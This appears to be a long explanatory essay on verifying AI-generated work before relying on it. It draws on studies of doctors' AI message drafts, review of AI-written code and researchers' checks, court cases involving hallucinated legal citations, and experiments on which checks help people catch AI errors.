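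Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. Edits are therefore weak evidence that somebody has checked the content.

After the simulation, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. This explanation fits older research on automation, but they did not test it by varying the share of faulty drafts.

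This study was small, with four errors and no real patients, and it doesn't show how often the same doctors would make such mistakes in replies they wrote themselves. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in pilots with real patients used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. These clinicians may have been more careful than the doctors in the simulation, but the edits alone cannot show whether they found the errors in the drafts.

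Reviewing drafts also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. The researchers built a tool that measures how closely AI replies match what doctors would write. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (2026) reports their conclusion that the drafts often create more editing work than they save. A doctor who needs the drafts to save time is under pressure to edit them less.

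### Who reviews AI-written code

Software teams have a formal step for later review. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and someone else can inspect it before it becomes part of the project. AI coding agents now submit pull requests too.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents in popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by other AI agents, and a person visibly took part in 16%.

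Little of this is specific to AI-written code. In projects that received pull requests from both AI agents and people, humans visibly took part in reviewing or discussing 30% of the AI changes and 31% of the human changes, with unreviewed changes included in the totals. But about a quarter of human comments on the AI agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on changes by human authors. Duma and colleagues also point out that a maintainer can read a change and approve it silently, so the share that nobody read may be well below 61%.

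When people do review AI-generated code, they seem to spend more effort on it than on human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

Developers also say they are stricter with AI. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about AI-authored and human-authored pull requests. If some doubt remained at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI-authored change, while 19.4% would block a human-authored one. But the paper also cites an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision to some code. Telling them that an AI had written it made no reliable difference, and they accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex. A reviewer can mean to hold AI code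 to a higher standard and still miss its errors, especially in complex code, where the author most needs a second reader.

The author's own check before code review is often incomplete too. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) covers 1,149 developers who answered in October 2025. Of these, 48% completely agreed that they always check AI-generated code before committing it (saving it to the project's history), and another 27% somewhat agreed. Developers who don't always check may still check most of the time, so the headline of ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* goes further than the survey when it says nearly half of developers don't check AI code. Sonar sells tools for verifying code, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

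*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.1% of 116 developers surveyed in Bangladesh said they had at some time accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Surveys of this kind cannot show how many errors slip through. Developers who said they read the code carefully reported fewer such bugs, but this is a correlation between answers in a single survey.

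### Scientific code without a second reader

Researchers who write their own software often have no reviewer. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 usable accounts from a 2025 survey, mostly of people at American universities. Each person described one task they did with AI and how they judged the result.

| Check described | Share of accounts |
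|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague or supervisor | 2.0% |

Code that runs without crashing may still drop the wrong rows or use the wrong formula. Some people could judge the output directly, for example by looking at a chart to see whether it was the one they wanted. But a mistake in data handling may produce a result that looks right, and a scientist exploring new data may not know what the correct result looks like.

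People's confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task. A colleague who receives AI-generated code and is told that it works therefore learns little about whether anyone has tested it.

Each account is a recollection of one episode, and O'Brien and colleagues counted a check only if the person mentioned it, so the true shares are probably higher. Still, if a large share of these researchers routinely relied on a colleague's review, such a review should have appeared in more than ten of the 506 accounts.

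### Faults that stay in the code

Another test of the promise of a later revision is whether the faults disappear. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked 464,900 faults that AI-written changes had introduced into public software projects, according to automatic code-checking tools. In the latest versions of the projects, 22.7% of the faults remained. Among faults more than nine months old, 22.8% remained, so a fault that survives the first few months may well be permanent.

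The other 77% may be weak evidence that a later reviewer would clear the 0.73 threshold, because some of those faults may have disappeared only when somebody deleted or rewrote the code around them. The fixes also came after the code had joined a public project, where people could already be using it. In one popular tool, an AI agent's change referred to a variable that didn't exist, which caused an error whenever the program reached that line. The maintainer took 42 days to fix it.

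Most of the faults were also minor. About 89% of those the tools found were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it fail. Leaving some of these alone may be sensible. The tools also cannot detect code that runs correctly but does the wrong thing for its users, so the survival rate is weak evidence about the errors that matter most.

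People who build prototypes commonly leave security and testing for later. The software teams described in *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) repeatedly found that early AI-built products that "look done" failed basic security scans. The faults included passwords or keys written into the code, and missing login checks. Scans can catch such faults only if a team runs them. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of research and practitioners' writing, offers no rule for when a prototype may go into production, and it found no source that tests whether a minimum set of checks is enough.

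None of these studies counted how many prototypes went into production unrevised. In Sonar's survey, 88% of respondents said their teams use AI for prototypes, 73% for customer-facing software and 58% for critical services, but a team may write its critical software separately from its prototypes and review it thoroughly.

### Light and full post-editing

Translators commonly decide how much revision a text needs before work starts. Correcting a machine translation is called post-editing, and clients can order it at two levels. In light post-editing, the translator corrects errors of meaning, restores anything the machine left out and rewrites what a reader could not understand, but leaves clumsy wording alone. In full post-editing, the translator also corrects the style, tone and terminology until the text reads like a good human translation.

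An invented example from a kitchen appliance manual shows the difference. The original tells the user to unplug the appliance before cleaning it and not to use hot water.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Machine translation | Before the cleaning, pull the mains plug. Use hot water. |
| After light post-editing | Before the cleaning, pull the mains plug. Do not use hot water. |
| After full post-editing | Unplug the appliance before cleaning it. Do not use hot water. |

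The translator corrects the instruction about hot water at both levels, because light post-editing lowers the standard for style but not for meaning. The faulty sentence is in good English, so a translator who read only the English text would probably fix the awkward first sentence and leave the dangerous second one. She therefore has to compare the translation with the original even for a light edit.

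The light version might be enough for a technician who needs to know what a foreign manual says, while the manufacturer would want the full version for its customers. The client chooses a level in advance to tell the translator which faults to correct and when to stop. The analyst could similarly ask her colleague to compare every figure with the study, make sure the memo states which region the study covered, and leave the wording alone. The levels are a trade convention, though, and choosing one doesn't guarantee that the translator will find the errors it covers.

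### Why the revision fails

A draft can anchor the person revising it, keeping her close to its content and wording even where she would have written something else. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) looked for this influence in 47 people who each wrote two pieces about a short story by O. Henry, one with the help of a complete AI answer and the other with an outline. The researchers compared every piece with the AI's text, including pieces by people who had not seen it, because two texts about the same story will share some words anyway. People who saw the complete answer wrote pieces closer to it in wording and sentiment.

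This experiment shows that a draft influences what people write, but not that it makes them miss errors, because the AI's suggestions were accurate. Anchoring could explain why the doctors who edited a faulty reply left the error in place, but they may not have known the right answer. Anchoring might be especially harmful when a draft leaves something out. If the analyst's memo never mentions other regions, nothing in it prompts the colleague to ask about them. This is conjecture, but it fits Skitka's finding that training did not reduce omission errors.

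There is better evidence that polish hides faults. Graders gave consultants' AI-assisted recommendations higher marks even when the recommendations were wrong. In Sonar's survey, 61% of developers agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. *Lost in Code Generation* (2025) argues that polished interfaces have long tempted people to treat prototypes as finished products, and that AI makes this worse because the prototypes now also work. A person's first draft also tends to be rough where the writer was unsure, which shows a reviser where to look, whereas an AI draft may be equally smooth throughout.

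Two people can also each rely on the other to check. Suppose the analyst skims the client memo because her colleague will read it, and finds only 20% of the errors. Her colleague assumes she has compared the figures with the study, reads mainly for tone, and finds 40%. If their checks are independent, together they catch 52% of the errors, fewer than the 60% the analyst would have caught alone by checking properly.

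The evidence that people check less when they expect someone else to do it is indirect. Skitka's crews of two did no better than people working alone, but the experiment did not establish that the crew members were relying on each other. Rahman and colleagues found that 29.3% of practitioners would pause the review of an AI-authored pull request because it was unclear who owned the code, twice the 14.6% for human-authored ones. This shows that reviewers notice when responsibility is unclear, but it doesn't show how many errors result. How often people check less for this reason is still conjecture.

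Finally, a deadline can prevent the later review from happening. The later reviewer's r is the chance that the review takes place multiplied by the share of errors it finds when it does. A colleague who catches 90% of errors but gets to only three memos in four has an r of 0.675. That is below the threshold of 0.73, so the analyst should check the client memo herself.

Several sources suggest that people check less when they are short of time. O'Brien and colleagues report that some researchers under time pressure gave up close scrutiny first, and one admitted, "I guess I am frequently running untested code." Office workers also told Lee and colleagues that lack of time was an obstacle. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes studies in which developers using AI released more software but worked longer hours and fixed problems after release. None of these sources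 measures how often people cancel a planned review. Cancellations seem likely to be most common in the busiest weeks, when the drafts have probably also had the least attention.

### Making the later check dependable

The analyst can rely on a later check more safely if one named person has agreed to do it. Otherwise, everyone can assume that somebody else did it. She can also ask a named reviewer whether they have the time, sources and knowledge to find the errors she is leaving. The earlier finding on accountability and automated aids somewhat supports naming a reviewer, although it doesn't concern AI drafts.

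The reviewer also needs to know where the weak points are. Programmers often mark unfinished work with a comment that begins with "TODO". In *TODO*, Al Mujahid and Imran (2026) collected 6,540 comments that mentioned AI tools and found 81 in which the programmer also admitted a shortcoming in the code. In 17 of these, the programmer had put off testing or checking. One comment read, "test this Copilot generated code". Another was more useful because it identified the problem. The programmer wrote that Copilot had suggested the function and "I have no clue what the regex is doing". (A regex is a compact pattern for searching text.) Neither comment gave a reviewer's name or a date.

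A general label such as "AI-generated" is less useful to a reviewer than a note about the specific fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognise machine-generated code without help, so the label does give reviewers new information. But it doesn't identify the fault, and one pull request may mix human code, AI code and later repairs. The book also warns that reviewers may stop noticing the label once nearly every change has one. For the client memo, a note such as "growth figure in paragraph two not compared with the study" would be better. If the analyst hasn't checked the rest either, she should say so, or her colleague may assume the unmarked passages are sound.

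The last safeguard is to block the memo from going to the client until the named colleague has approved it. Software teams can set up their projects to reject any change that a reviewer hasn't approved, and they can also require changes to pass automatic tests. An office can do much the same by letting only the reviewer send the final version. If the colleague runs out of time, the memo will then be late, but it won't go out unchecked.

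A block makes the review far more likely to happen, but it doesn't make the reviewer read more carefully. The doctors in the simulation had to act before any message went out, and most still sent the errors. The analyst's colleague should have to record what she compared with the study before she can approve the memo, because she could press a button without knowing the figures. If the colleague is away on Friday and nobody else can review the memo, the analyst should either hold it back or spend the $40 on checking it herself.

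## Noticing that the output now serves a more serious use

An approval step protects only the outputs that someone submits. Nobody would have submitted the analyst's summary on Monday, when it was private, but by Friday two paragraphs of it were in a client's report.

Stakes can outgrow the original estimate in several ways, and each has a sign that the user can watch for.

| What changes | Sign | Example |
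|---|---|---|
| The output reaches a new audience | The user sends, pastes or attaches it | A private summary goes into a client's report |
| It becomes a record | Somebody signs it, dates it or saves it to an official file | A note on why the firm rejected a supplier goes into the supplier's file |
| Other people reuse it | Somebody asks for a copy, or starts a new document from an old one | A colleague copies the analyst's market figures into a budget |
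| It is repeated at scale | One text goes to a whole list, or software sends it automatically | A reply to one customer becomes the standard reply |
| It could harm someone else | The text names a person, or somebody else will act on it | A manager uses a summary of job applications to choose whom to interview |

Suppose a reply to one customer has a 5% chance of containing an error, a check catches 60% of errors, as with the memo, and a mistake would cost $20 to fix. Checking the reply is worth 60 cents. If the analyst saves it as a template, which takes a single click, and the firm sends it to 3,000 customers, the same mistake costs $60,000 and the same check is worth $1,800.

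A more serious use can also raise p, because more faults count as serious. The omission of the remark about the single region hardly mattered while the analyst was deciding whether to read the study, but it could mislead a client who sells in four regions. Even an accurate estimate of p from Monday is therefore too low for Friday.

### From a search answer to an official file

A case in England shows how a casual answer can become part of an official record. In April 2026, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that her written record of the decision cited a nonexistent court ruling three times. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The boy's lawyers discovered the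 problem only after the CPS gave them the record in October.

According to the Guardian, the false citation came from an AI response during an internet search. People often glance at such answers and move on, but this one went into the written reasons for prosecuting a child. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the High Court called the matter "unsatisfactory" but found that it did not affect the outcome.

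Law Gazette reports that in an earlier case, an appeal against extradition, the CPS relied on non-existent authorities in its grounds of opposition, and a junior barrister then used the same two false citations in another document. Errors can spread this way because someone who copies a citation from a colleague's document may reasonably assume that the colleague looked it up.

People can make the same assumption about their own old work. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy lawyer who explained a filing full of AI errors by saying that he had used an earlier template and had not verified its citations. The judge ordered him and his clients to pay nearly $30,000 in legal fees. A template that caused no trouble before may be sound, or it may contain errors that nobody checked for.

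### Mata v. Avianca

The first well-known case of invented citations in an American federal court was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, the claimant's lawyers needed precedents to oppose a motion to dismiss. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions, so they used ChatGPT. Their submission cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with quotations.

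The false citations looked real. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, even listed a real judge on the panel, according to *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a later ruling on similar conduct. But the reference given for *Varghese* led to a different case, so looking it up would have exposed the problem.

When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had produced those too. Asking ChatGPT for the full text could not verify the citations, though it might have seemed like a check, because the errors had come from ChatGPT.

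In June 2023 the judge, Kevin Castel, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. According to Charlotin's summary of the ruling, he imposed the sanctions partly because the lawyers had defended the citations instead of promptly correcting them.

### A government brief in 2026

By 2026 lawyers had had three years of warnings, yet Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer who had practised for 30 years, made a similar mistake. *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, sets out the facts. Renfer was representing the government against Derence Fivehouse, who had sued over a change to the medication that a military health programme covers.

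Renfer testified that on 22 December 2025 he found he had saved another document over his draft of a brief. He said he "panicked" and used AI to catch up. His legal assistant filed the result the next day on his instructions. Renfer said he had meant to check it and "could have sworn" that he had edited it. By his account, he intended the AI output as a draft to revise and had it filed unrevised by mistake.

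The brief cited real cases, but much of what it said about them was false. Judge Robert Numbers listed eight false or inaccurate passages about three appeals court decisions. Several quoted words that appeared nowhere in the opinion. One cited page 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295. In his reply, Fivehouse pointed out the fabrications.

To check those passages, Renfer would have had to compare his brief with three published opinions. A text search would have found the false quotations in minutes, and reading the relevant parts to confirm what the courts had decided might have taken a few hours. He had time, because the brief was not due until 30 December.

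The error had far greater consequences for him. He told the court that he had decided to leave his job, and news reports said the Department of Justice fired him the day after the hearing. The department's Office of Professional Responsibility opened an investigation. Judge Numbers also publicly reprimanded him but did not fine him, because losing the job was a heavier burden than the usual fines, which ranged from $1,000 to $6,000 in the cases the judge cited. Fivehouse and the court also had to spend time on the false passages.

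Numbers concluded that Renfer had knowingly submitted false material. He did not find Renfer's account of the panic credible, because a week still remained. Renfer had also first told the court that the problem was a clerical error, and he admitted using AI only when the judge questioned him about the passages one by one. The case is therefore weak evidence that a careful person can lose track of a draft.

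Judge Numbers wrote in a footnote to the ruling that the legal arguments in Renfer's filings were valid. If Renfer had asked only whether the AI's draft reached the right conclusion, he might have judged it good enough. But a brief must also describe each case accurately, because the judge relies on what it says.

### When the tool is only supposed to edit

Lawyers may also underestimate the risk when they ask AI to polish a text instead of writing one. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court found 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in a brief by the lawyer Heather Hersh. She told the court that she had used AI only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. Chief Judge Elrod rejected this explanation, concluding that AI had drafted much or all of the brief, and Hersh had to pay $2,500.

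Another case, *Leiske v. Kidd* in the Delaware Court of Chancery, gives better evidence that editing can introduce errors. The defendants identified false citations and quotations five days after the plaintiffs filed their brief. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the plaintiffs' lawyer acknowledged using AI to revise the brief without verifying its citations. The lawyer's corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

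When a user asks an AI to "tighten this section", the AI can introduce wording that nobody has checked. The user may assume that an earlier check of the section still covers the new version. If the edit changed a quotation, a figure or a description of a source, she needs to compare that passage with the source again.

### What the count of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started his database in 2025 to find out whether invented material was a problem in courts. It had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 23 November the total was 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The cases come from dozens of countries, though American ones are easier to find because US court information is more accessible. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most cases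 involve people representing themselves.

The total keeps growing, but the number of new cases has been falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. He also thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered, whereas Elrod wrote in February that the problem was getting worse.

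The count cannot settle this disagreement. It mostly includes cases in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. It omits errors that nobody noticed and those that the parties resolved without a ruling. The numbers could be falling because lawyers make fewer errors or because the remaining errors are harder to spot. Elrod observes that the problem now often involves false quotations from real cases, which are harder to recognise than invented cases.

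A lawyer also can't use the database's count to estimate the chance that her own draft is wrong, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. If they prepared 40,000 that way in a quarter, 400 cases would be 1% of them, but if they prepared 4 million, 400 cases would be 0.01%.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) avoids part of this problem by checking 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers instead of waiting for complaints. Its conservative estimate is 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. Preprint moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of them. A comparable study of court filings would have to sample filings at random and look up every citation.

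### Which lawyers appear in the database

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis by Pfefferkorn, looked at 114 American cases in which lawyers had submitted such filings. The court orders dated from June 2023 to October 2025 and involved 129 firms and government offices.

| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
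| More than 25 lawyers | 11 | 8.5% |
| Government offices | 2 | 1.6% |

The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%. Only 34 cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of these, but six involved tools from Westlaw and three involved tools from LexisNexis, both specialist legal publishers.

The figures don't show that lawyers in small firms are more careless, because the denominator is missing here too. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so these would account for many of the cases even if all lawyers made errors at the same rate. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing, and small firms may use AI more.

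Tests of legal research tools come closer to measuring p. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in tools that look up documents before answering. Pfefferkorn lists the products tested as Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, Ask Practical Law AI and OpenAI's general model GPT-4. Some of the makers had advertised their legal tools as free of hallucinations or able to avoid them.

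These rates are too old to use as estimates for late 2026, because models have improved greatly since GPT-4. They do show that a specialist product can give wrong answers even when it has access to real documents. A lawyer who wants a current figure could count the errors in a sample of her own tool's answers, as the analyst did with her memos.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

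Invented references have also reached government policy work. In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of a computer system that helps enforce welfare recipients' obligations. The department had commissioned the review from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. In October the Associated Press reported that the review cited nonexistent academic works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

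Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who studies health and welfare law, noticed the problem because the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. Deloitte produced a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a generative AI model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

The references mattered even if the recommendations were sound, because the department had paid for an independent assessment and officials or researchers could have cited its sources in later work. Welfare recipients also had an interest in the review's accuracy, though they had no say in how Deloitte wrote it. The refund returned some of the department's money but did nothing for them.

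Neither Deloitte's checks nor the department's caught the false references before publication. An outside reader who happened to know the field found them. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*, describes AI hallucinations in a report by KPMG, another large consulting firm, the following June.

### The checking rule for one filing

The checking rule shows how much a change of use can matter to a lawyer. In an example with invented figures, she asks an assistant to summarise the case law on a question, and there is a 20% chance that the answer contains a false quotation or misdescribes a case. Comparing every citation with the published opinion takes three hours, costs $600, and finds 95% of such errors.

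At first a lawyer only wants the AI to tell her which cases to read. An error would waste about $200 of her time. Later she pastes the AI's text into a brief. If the brief contains an error, there is a 50% chance that the other side or the judge notices it. That would cost her $20,000 in fines, explanations and lost work, and cost her client, her opponent and the court another $10,000. The average loss from an error in the brief is therefore 0.5 × $30,000, or $15,000.

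| | Her own notes | The filed brief |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from an error she misses (L) | $200 | $15,000 |
| Average loss if she doesn't check (p × L) | $40 | $3,000 |
| Value of the check (p × d × L) | $38 | $2,850 |
| Cost of the check (c) | $600 | $600 |

She is right to leave the notes unchecked, but she should check the brief before filing it. Checking the brief is worthwhile as long as the chance of an error is above about 4%. The check is worth $1,900 to her even if she ignores everyone else's losses.

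Errors can do harm even if, as a lawyer might hope, nobody notices them. As Numbers points out, some judges lack the time to verify every citation, and a decision based on false authority can be unjust. Without counting that harm, if the chance of detection were only 10%, the check would be worth $570, slightly less than it costs. If each hidden error did even $200 of harm on average, the check would be worthwhile.

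A better tool could also change the result. With a 2% chance of error, the full check would be worth only $285, so by this calculation she would skip it. She still shouldn't file the brief unchecked, because her client and her opponent haven't agreed to bear the risk, and she owes the court an accurate account of the law whatever the average loss.

She might look for a cheaper check. Hicks describes free tools for checking AI's legal work against real court records. Confirming that each case exists would have exposed the fake citations in *Mata*, but not the problem with Renfer's, because all three cases he cited were real.

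### Negligence, or tools and pressure

Many judges treat these cases as plain negligence or worse. Elrod wrote that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance of the risk, if they ever could. The CPS took a similar view of its own mistake in the extradition appeal, telling the judge that AI may have been the immediate source but "the operative cause was human error", according to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*. The lawyer in the example would also be negligent under Hand's formula, since a $600 precaution would guard against an average loss of $3,000.

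Some lawyers had ample opportunity to do better. Brinsa reports that the lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a lawyer repeatedly filed false citations until the judge imposed sanctions that ended the case. National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that he had failed to "learn from his mistakes".

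Pfefferkorn accepts that lawyers are responsible for everything they file, but she also points to their working conditions. Lawyers in small firms often have heavy caseloads and too little support, and AI tools can seem to offer help with both. Vendors have oversold the tools' accuracy, and in many of the cases she studied, the lawyer hadn't understood that the tools could be wrong. The lawyers in *Mata* turned to ChatGPT partly because they lacked full access to a research service.

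Both explanations can be true, because one is about who is responsible for an error and the other is about why errors happen. A lawyer who could have opened three opinions in an afternoon is still at fault despite the pressure, but blaming the lawyer doesn't explain why so many people make the same mistake, or why Charlotin expects better tools to reduce it. The database and the Stanford analysis can't show how much pressure contributes, because they have no comparison group of equally busy lawyers who checked their work.

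The negligence view is hardest to apply to people without lawyers. Pfefferkorn found 160 American cases involving them in the same data, compared with 114 involving lawyers. Many people cannot afford a lawyer and may not know how to look up a precedent or tell whether it supports their argument. Checking the output is hard for them and catches few errors, yet they may lose their home or their children if the case goes badly.

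Numbers calls for harsher court sanctions to deter lawyers. These should help with lawyers who know they are taking a risk. They will do less for someone who still thinks of the text as notes or a rough draft, just as raising the stakes in the laboratory did little for people who misjudged the AI's accuracy. Such a lawyer needs a reminder when the use changes, as she pastes the text into the brief or tells an assistant to file it.

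## Checking so that errors are found

Noticing that the stakes have risen helps only if the person then picks a check that can find the error. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* asked ChatGPT for the full text of their cases, but ChatGPT had invented those cases. The choice of check determines both the cost, c, and the catch rate, d, in the checking rule. The table lists common checks in rough order of increasing c, estimated for a page of text or a small piece of code.

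| Check | Rough cost | Can find | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 2 minutes | Contradictions, garbled sentences, totals that don't add up | Plausible wrong figures, omissions |
| Running tests that already exist | Seconds to minutes | Crashes, wrong results in the tested cases | Cases nobody thought to test |
| Asking a second AI | 1 to 2 minutes | Slips peculiar to the first AI | Mistakes that both AIs make |
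| Opening the cited source | 1 to 3 minutes per claim | Invented references, false quotations, miscopied figures | Errors in the source itself |
| Searching independently | 2 to 5 minutes per claim | Outdated or disputed claims, unreliable sources | Errors that many websites repeat |
| Redoing part of the work | 10 minutes to several hours | Wrong calculations and methods | Errors in the other parts |
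| Asking an expert | A fee, or days of waiting | Wrong assumptions, important omissions | Details the expert doesn't look up |

Rereading AI output is easy because it requires nothing but the output, and for the same reason it seldom exposes a wrong figure. An analyst can read "growth of 14%" ten times without learning that the cited study gives 4%, but she would find the error within a minute of opening the study.

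*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) advises students to match the check to the task. They should look up every reference that a general-purpose model generates, but may spot-check facts that a tool has extracted from papers it can open, because errors are rarer there. Spot checks are a good way to estimate p, but they don't find errors in the claims the student skips, so a claim that matters needs its own check, whichever kind of tool produced it.

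The same check is harder or more expensive for some people than for others. *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that unreliable connections, paywalls and expensive mobile data make it harder to verify an answer.

### Why suspicion is a poor guide

Many people check only what looks wrong. People who do this treat doubting an answer, checking it, and relying on it as a single step. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate the three and note that a fluent wrong answer may never prompt doubt.

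In one example from an experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), people judged answers about an article on the capercaillie, a threatened grouse. According to the correct answer, leaving food out for predators cut nest losses from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. The wrong answer reported a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. If anything, the 130% in the correct answer looks more suspicious than either figure in the wrong one.

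Suppose the analyst reads 200 claims, of which 20 are wrong. Five of the wrong claims look odd to her, and so do 15 of the right ones. She checks the 20 odd-looking claims and finds five errors. One in four of her checks finds an error, so the method seems to work well, but it misses 15 of the 20 errors.

Suspicion helps when an error has visible signs. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when they noticed inconsistencies in the explanations. Checking claims that look odd is sensible, as long as the user also checks important claims that look fine.

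### When checking is cheap compared with the task

The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are the main source of the view that people check AI advice when checking takes little effort compared with doing the task. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested an answer, which was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

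The highlighted path reduced over-reliance on mazes 50 squares wide, but it did not reliably change how often people accepted wrong suggestions on mazes 10 or 25 squares wide. Following the path saves a lot of effort only when the maze is hard to solve. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were tedious to follow and did no better than a suggestion alone. In a small exploratory test that showed the part of the path beyond the wall in blue, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

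In the reward experiment, 114 people worked on the hardest mazes for 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. But the highlighted path, which half of them saw, had an estimated effect more than twice that of the higher pay. Making a check easier may therefore prevent more over-reliance than telling people to take it seriously.

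These explanations were unusually helpful because they always contained a visible flaw when the answer was wrong, which may not be true of a language model's explanations.

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* generalizes this point, arguing that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. A path through a maze does this, and so does a sentence from a trusted source that states the fact in question. Highlighting the words that led an AI to call a hotel review fake does not, because it shows how the AI reached its answer but not whether the review is fake.

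Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people with AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain. In the remaining three, people gained even without the explanations, when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already published, so the pattern illustrates their theory more than it tests it. They also think that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

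Later research on language models mostly supports the earlier findings. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* found that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Clickable sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

### Source passages or an AI's explanation

Irons and colleagues compared three ways to help people check AI answers. They asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 AI-extracted answers about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw an explanation written by an AI.

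| Support | Seconds per answer | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% | about 2% |

The last two columns follow from the accuracy and acceptance figures. Out of 1,000 answers, 300 would be wrong. People with the AI explanation would accept 865 and judge 808 correctly, so they must accept nearly all of the 700 right answers and about 180 of the 300 wrong ones.

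The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in catching errors was large and clear. Accuracy is a poor measure of a check because most answers are right, so a person who accepts nearly everything still scores well. People caught the most errors with the passages but also rejected more right answers, though the analyst usually only has to look again when that happens.

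The AI explanation did badly partly because of its instructions. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify the answer whether it was right or wrong, while participants read that a different AI would check the answer. An AI told to look for errors might have done better. But users often ask an assistant to explain its answer, which is close to what this model did.

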